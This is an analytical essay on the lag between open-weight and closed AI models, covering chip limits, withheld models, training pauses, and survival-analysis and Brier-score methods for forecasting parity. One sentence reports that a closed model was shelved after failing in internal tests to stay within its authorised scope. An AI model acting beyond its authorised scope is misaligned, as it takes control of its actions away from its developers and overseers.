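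Releasing a model's weights can still make sense for a start-up that is short of chips. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all. Krywko (2026) argues in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights lets K3 spread by running on other companies' computers. Moonshot would have less reason to do this if it obtained enough computing power to serve its own customers, so success could lead a developer to close its models.

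Governments could change how close open models stay to closed ones faster than the market could. In late July, less than a week after K3's launch, the White House suggested that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models or impose sanctions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, circulated a letter against restrictions on open models, and by the end of that week 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed it. Despite Xi's speech, China was reportedly considering limits of its own, which might stop people abroad from downloading Chinese weights.

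Either restriction could leave American companies with only models from the US or its allies. By Raschka's December figures, a company that had to switch from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, would immediately fall nearly three months further behind.

### Models that closed developers hold back

Public scores leave out the strongest closed models when their developers restrict or withhold them. Anthropic at first gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It reserved the model's full hacking capabilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a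 Reuters summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

Release delays give a rough idea of how far the public gap understates the true one. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Claude Fable 5 came out 114 days after Mythos finished training. According to Lambert, Chinese developers used to publish their weights within about a week of finishing training. If those intervals also applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed model it matched, the public gap of 64 days would imply a true gap of 64 + 114 − 7 = 171 days, or more than five and a half months. The true gap could be much smaller, because delays vary between models and larger open models now take longer to prepare.

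Brand expects the most capable models to become less accessible, while capabilities just below the frontier become cheap and widely available. If he is right, open models could get closer to the best closed models the public can use while falling further behind the ones labs keep private. Distillation would also become harder, because developers can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.

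A closed model can also become unavailable for political reasons. Fable was unavailable worldwide for three weeks after the US government tried to restrict it to American citizens, according to Hindustan Times. During those weeks, open models were closer to the best available closed model, although no open developer had made any progress. The episode also prompted companies to try open models in case they lost access again.

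### Pauses in training

A pause in training affects the gap differently from a decision not to release a model, because it slows the closed laboratories themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt in August to some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, and the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. In late September, OpenAI stopped further tool-use training of its most capable models until it had additional safeguards.

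Such pauses can narrow the gap, but these were probably too short or too limited to narrow it much. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of lost progress is about half a point, while the gap averaged 8 points in early 2026.

The frontier also keeps moving unless every leading company pauses at once. While OpenAI was holding back, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's index in December. A company that pauses one type of training can continue other research, so it may recover some of the lost progress when training resumes.

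### AI-assisted research

Closed developers can speed up their own research with their best models, including models that nobody else can use. In April, Epoch AI judged that the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models as raters, and the share of work Claude led under human supervision doesn't show how much faster the work went.

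Faster research at closed laboratories would widen the score gap, but not necessarily the time lag. If open developers can use an equally capable model six months later, and have enough chips to run it, their research speeds up six months later too.

The condition about chips is the weak point, because a company with ten times the compute can run many more copies of an AI researcher and test many more of its ideas. K would then grow even if the ratio of chips stayed the same, because closed developers would improve their methods faster than others could copy them. Open developers can reduce the difference by using publicly available closed models for their own research, but only while they have access.

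### Convergence or divergence?

Cloutier and colleagues make the best case that the gap will continue to shrink. They find that the time open models need to catch up has halved in each era so far, and if it halves once more, it will fall to about 2.4 to 3 months. They argue that no method stays secret for long, especially when developers can distil. Lambert suspects that Chinese companies spend less for the same result, which would help explain how they can afford to keep up. He also expects that outside companies could train Kimi K3 further to match closed models in specialised fields, which they can do only because they have its weights.

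This argument supports a shorter lag rather than parity. A time that keeps halving never reaches zero, and even on this account every new method reopens the gap. The argument also depends heavily on access to chips and to closed models' answers, both of which became harder to get in the autumn of 2026.

Tom's Hardware warned in late November that the gap could widen, with Chinese models falling up to nine months behind because of the chip rule and the safeguards against distillation. It cited Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But it doesn't show how it arrived at nine months, and it treats a six-to-seven-month lag in hacking as if it applied to intelligence in general. The index's tests had also just changed, so the 18-point difference can't be compared with earlier ones.

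Epoch AI reached a similar but more cautious conclusion before either obstacle had its full effect. It thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years and might grow, partly because of the enormous data centres under construction in the US. It was much less certain about the longer run, when China may produce competitive chips. Tang Jie of Zhipu, who seems to have good reason to claim the opposite, has said that the gap may be widening.

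For the first half of 2027, the case for divergence is stronger because it rests on specific delays at the two companies that have recently led open development, whereas the case for convergence rests on a pattern in three past eras. But the lag would reach nine or ten months only if the chip rule works and every other open developer falls short of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The scores available in December provide almost no evidence about either condition. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks before the rule took effect, and data centres that already served Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences.

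## How should one forecast when open models will match closed ones?

A forecaster should write down the question before looking at any trend. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and an open model has already matched it on one test, so the question "When will an open model match Astra?" needs to specify what counts as a match.

Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored above Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 62 days after Astra's release. On the ECI, open models almost certainly had not matched Astra by early December. There seems to be no public ECI score for K3.1 Pro, but Kimi K3, the model it builds on, had a preliminary score of 155.5 in July, more than 10 points below Astra. For comparison, DeepSeek's R1 raised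 the open record by only 6.7 points.

### Writing the question

A good forecasting question specifies which version of a benchmark it uses. Epoch AI listed Astra's ECI as 167 in September, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166. The simplest solution is to compare the open model's score with whatever score Astra has in the same table at that time. The Artificial Analysis index changed even more. PYMNTS reported in November that the company had rebuilt it so that developers can't train on most of the test. Raschka avoids this problem by always using version 1 of the Progress Index, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

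The forecast also depends on the subject. Lee gives Astra 170 on a version of the ECI limited to mathematics but 164 on one limited to software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. An open model that scored 165 in software engineering would have passed Astra but not matched the closed frontier.

The question should also specify who runs the test. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) lists two scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, 65.7% from Moonshot and 67.2% from Artificial Analysis. That 1.5-point difference could change the answer to a close question.

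A forecast should also specify how close a score must be to count as a match. In Epoch AI's May table, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 on 7 April 2026, just short of GPT-5's 150.00. Thirteen days later, Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5. Accepting any score within a tenth of a point would have made the date of the match 13 days earlier, and accepting any score that is statistically hard to tell apart from GPT-5's can make it months earlier.

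For questions about the moving frontier, the forecaster has to decide whether restricted and unreleased models count. Restricted models can count if an independent evaluator has published their scores. Unreleased ones usually can't, because nobody outside the company could check the answer.

Finally, a forecaster has to choose which dates to count between. EconoTimes wrote that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a closed model's level "within 93 days", counting to 3 December, but the weights were released after 64 days.

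For Astra, these choices lead to a question like this:

> By 30 June 2027, will anyone have published the weights of a model whose central ECI estimate is at least as high as GPT-6 Astra's in the same Epoch AI table?

The question also needs a date for checking the table, perhaps two months after the deadline, because evaluators take time to test a new model. It needs a rule for what happens if Epoch AI stops publishing the index.

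### Adding past lags to Astra's release date

The quickest forecast adds a past lag to 3 September 2026.

| Past lag | What it measures | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | ECI, open model statistically hard to tell apart from the closed one | Early January 2027 |
| 6 months | ECI, open model has the higher central estimate | Early March 2027 |
| 8–10 months | Private benchmarks, average over score thresholds | May to July 2027 |

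The six-month figure fits the question best because the question requires an equal or higher central estimate. With a looser requirement, the forecast would be January.

All three lags are backward-looking, but forecasting when open models will match closed ones requires a forward-looking lag. The two kinds of lag can differ a lot because open models rarely get exactly the same score as a closed model.

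Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6, came out 153 days before it, so K2.6 was about five months behind. But K2.6 was also the first open model to match GPT-5, which had come out 256 days earlier. A forecast in August 2025 that an open model would match GPT-5 in five months would have been more than three months too early.

Extrapolating the scores themselves also gives a later date than March. Kimi K3 scored 155.5, which left open models 11.5 points short of 167. If they kept gaining 14 points a year, their average since 2023, they would reach 167 in late May 2027. As thezvi noted, K3 was on the trend for Chinese models, so its score is probably not an unusually low starting point.

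### Counting the levels that open models haven't reached

A better forecast uses the full distribution of past forward-looking lags, including those for capability levels that open models haven't reached yet. Leaving these out makes the estimated lag too short.

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for durations that may not have ended yet. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live after a treatment when some are still alive at the end of the study. A patient who is still alive after four years counts as "at least four years". Similarly, if no open model has reached a closed model's level after 191 days, a forecaster can record the lag as "at least 191 days".

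The levels in the next table come from Epoch AI's ECI data, which ends on 28 May 2026. The first level is the score of o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models. Each later level is the next record set by a closed model that is at least 2 points above the previous level.

| Closed model | ECI | Released | First open model to reach it | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.7 | 12 Sept 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | 130 |
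| o1 | 142.8 | 17 Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B (July version) | 220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145.1 | 25 Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B (July version) | 122 |
| o3 | 147.3 | 16 Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 Aug 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 256 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 18 Nov 2025 | None by 28 May 2026 | More than 191 |

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the chance that a level is still unreached after a given number of days. The estimate starts at 100%. Each time an open model reaches a level, the method multiplies the estimate by the share of the remaining levels that stayed unreached. A level that no open model has reached yet counts among the remaining levels for as long as analysts have observed it, then drops out.

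| Day | Levels remaining | What happens | Chance of still being unreached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro's level reached | 5/6 = 83% |
| 130 | 5 | o1-mini's level reached | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 191 | 4 | Gemini 3 Pro drops out | 67% |
| 220 | 3 | o1's level reached | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 256 | 2 | GPT-5's level reached | 44% × 1/2 = 22% |
| 286 | 1 | o3's level reached | 0% |

The median time for open models to match a closed record is 220 days, a little over seven months. This is the first day on which the chance that a record is still unmatched falls to half or less. Including two later records, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 Pro, would not change the median, because they had been out for only 112 and 35 days and open models had never matched a record that fast.

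Leaving out the unfinished case makes little difference in May 2026, but at the end of 2025 leaving out such cases would have made the estimate much too low. By then open models had reached three of the six levels, in 122, 130 and 220 days, with a median of 130. Including the three unfinished cases raises the Kaplan–Meier median to 220 days. Open models went on to need 286 days to reach o3's level, 256 to reach GPT-5's and, if Kimi K3's preliminary score is right, about 251 to reach Gemini 3 Pro's. The Kaplan–Meier median was also too low, but much closer than 130 days.

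Six levels are a very small sample. The standard error of the 44% figure is about 22 percentage points, and this understates the uncertainty because one release, Qwen3, accounts for two of the cases. The curve falls to zero at 286 days only because the longest observed case ended then. Open models took 16 months to reach GPT-4's level, so a forecaster should leave some probability for a delay much longer than 286 days.

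Counting from Astra's release, 122 days is 3 January 2027, the median of 220 days is 11 April and the maximum of 286 days is 16 June. The forecast should be later than these dates suggest, because Kimi K3 was so far short in July and the next large models from Moonshot and Z.ai may be late. Starting from the data and adjusting by judgement, a reasonable forecast is a 5% chance of a match by the end of January, 15% by the end of March, 50% by the end of June and 75% by the end of September.

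Forecasters should update their estimates as time passes. If no open model has matched Astra by the end of March, 209 days after its release, the two shortest past lags no longer apply. The remaining cases in which open models caught up suggest dates between 11 April and 16 June.

### Four ways the lag could behave

If closed models keep improving at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the best one would score about 177 by late May 2027, so an open model that reached 167 would still be behind. A parity forecast therefore depends on how the lag will change.

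The simplest assumption is a constant lag, in which each new open model is about as far behind as the average of earlier ones, with some noise. Under this assumption, one long lag doesn't help predict the next, and open models match closed ones only if closed progress stalls for longer than the lag. No closed model since GPT-4 has led the ECI for much more than three months, so with a six-month lag, open models would have almost no chance of matching closed ones on that index.

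The lag might instead drift randomly, with each value equal to the previous one plus a random change. The best forecast is then the latest lag, however unusual, and the uncertainty grows with the square root of time. The lag could reach zero by chance, which would mean parity, but it is as likely to grow as to shrink.

In a flattening trend, the lag shrinks by less each year as it approaches a floor. Suppose the lag is six months, the floor is three months, and open developers close half the remaining distance to the floor each year. The lag falls to 4.5 months after one year, 3.75 after two and about 3.4 after three. Open models can't reach parity unless the floor is zero, and it stays above zero if their developers have to see a closed model before copying it.

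The last possibility is the cycle that Cloutier and colleagues describe, in which a closed laboratory jumps ahead and open developers then catch up. Open models reach parity only if they catch up before the next jump. If jumps come at random, on average every m months, and catching up takes c months, the chance of this is e^(−c/m).

That formula gives very different answers depending on what counts as a jump. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. The last two methods they treat as starting a new era arrived about 14 months apart, which gives a 72% chance of catching up before the next jump. But ordinary releases raise the frontier too, and OpenAI and Anthropic together now produce one every 51 days on average. If each of those is a jump, the chance is about 6%. The lower figure is closer to a forecast of parity, because matching the first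 model of an era isn't parity if three better ones have followed.

### What data would tell them apart?

Each account predicts a different pattern in the lags.

| Account | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Constant lag | Lags scatter around one average, and an unusual lag is followed by an ordinary one |
| Random drift | Each lag resembles the one before, and changes are larger over longer periods |
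| Flattening trend | Lags keep falling, by less each time |
| Cycle | Lags are longest for the first closed model with a new method, then shorten |

The six ECI levels don't show whether the lag is constant or drifts randomly. In order of the closed models' release dates, the lags are 130, 220, 122, 286, 256 and about 251 days, using Kimi K3 for the last. The typical error is 77 days whether one forecasts each lag from the average of the earlier ones, as a constant lag implies, or from the one just before it, as random drift implies.

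The other two accounts fit this series less well. The lags don't fall, which counts against a flattening trend on the ECI, though not on coding tests. If the cycle account were right, open models should have taken unusually long to reach the level of o1-mini, which was among the first reasoning models, but they took only 130 days. They took more than twice as long to reach the level of o3, which came later and used the same basic method. Cloutier and colleagues' own tests fit their account better, since open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview on them.

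More data will come slowly. Closed models have set a new record at least 2 points higher about once every three months, so ten more records would take about two and a half years, plus the time open models need to match the last one. The next new method from a closed laboratory would be more informative than several ordinary releases. If the lag then lengthens sharply and later shrinks, that would support the cycle, while no unusual change would support a constant lag.

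### Brief and lasting parity

An open model is much more likely to match closed models for a few weeks than to keep matching them. The reason is clearest if the lag drifts randomly. Four of the open records on Raschka's chart were 71, 130, 95 and 64 days behind when their weights came out. If that variation is random drift, the lag typically moves by about 14 days in a month and 50 days in a year.

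If open models start 64 days behind, they have about a 10% chance of being level or ahead exactly a year later, and about a 20% chance of drawing level at some point during the year. The second figure is twice the first because, once the lag reaches zero, it is equally likely to end the year above or below zero. Three changes are far too few to estimate the drift well, but the factor of two doesn't depend on its size.

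Frequent closed releases make lasting parity harder still. With one every 51 days, there are about three and a half releases in 180 days. If open models had an even chance of staying level after each release, they would stay level for the full period about 9% of the time. Errors in the scores can also create brief parity, since a single lucky result can put an open model ahead until the next result.

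The two outcomes therefore need separate questions:

- **Brief parity:** On any day before 4 November 2027, will a model with published weights score at least as high on version 1 of the Progress Index as every closed model then open to the public?
- **Lasting parity:** Will that remain true every day for 180 days, starting before 4 November 2027?

### Combining the forecasts

A forecaster should combine the four accounts by averaging their probabilities, weighted by how plausible each account is. Their dates can't be averaged because some accounts don't give one. The example here uses equal weights because the record so far isn't enough to tell which account is right. The probabilities are judgements, except for the 20% for random drift.

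| Account | Weight | Chance of brief parity within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant lag | 25% | 10% |
| Random drift | 25% | 20% |
| Flattening trend | 25% | 10% |
| Cycle | 25% | 20% |
| Combined | 100% | 15% |

If the lag is constant, open models still have a 10% chance of matching closed ones, because lags on the Progress Index are short. The four releases lagged by an average of 90 days, so open models could catch up if closed progress paused for about three months. The chance is also 10% under the flattening trend, for the same reason. The combined chance of lasting parity is 9% of 15%, or a little over 1%. Both chances should be lower on the ECI, where the lag is longer.

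### Scoring the forecast later

A forecast is useful only if it does better than assuming that nothing will change. A simple way to check is to compare their Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and the forecaster can average them over several deadlines.

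Under the no-change forecast, the lag stays at exactly six months and an open model reaches Astra's level on 3 March 2027. The table compares this with two forecasts of the probability that an open model reaches that level by the end of January, March, June and September. One uses the Kaplan–Meier curve unchanged, and the other uses the adjusted figures of 5%, 15%, 50% and 75%.

| Open model reaches Astra's level in | Exactly six months | Kaplan–Meier curve | Adjusted forecast |
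|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027, on or after the 3rd | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| May 2027 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| August 2027 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

The adjustment improves the forecast only if open models take longer to catch up than past lags suggest. If they reach Astra's level in March or May, the unadjusted curve will have been more accurate. Publishing all three forecasts in advance lets readers check later whether the adjustment made the forecast more accurate.

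Forecasts of parity are harder to evaluate because parity is unlikely. The no-change forecast puts its probability at 0%, and the combined forecast puts it at 15%. If parity doesn't come within the year, the combined forecast scores 0.02 and the no-change forecast scores a perfect 0. If it does, they score 0.72 and 1. On average, the combined forecast scores better only if the true probability is above 7.5%, and one year of results on one index can't show whether it was that high.

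Forecasts of the lag's size can be scored sooner. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index. A no-change forecast for the next open record was therefore 95 days, and a forecast that averaged the lags of 71, 130 and 95 days was 99. The next record, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind, so the no-change forecast missed by 31 days and the average by 35. Repeating this for every new open record will give several results within a year or two, and a more elaborate method should have to beat the no-change forecast over that whole series.
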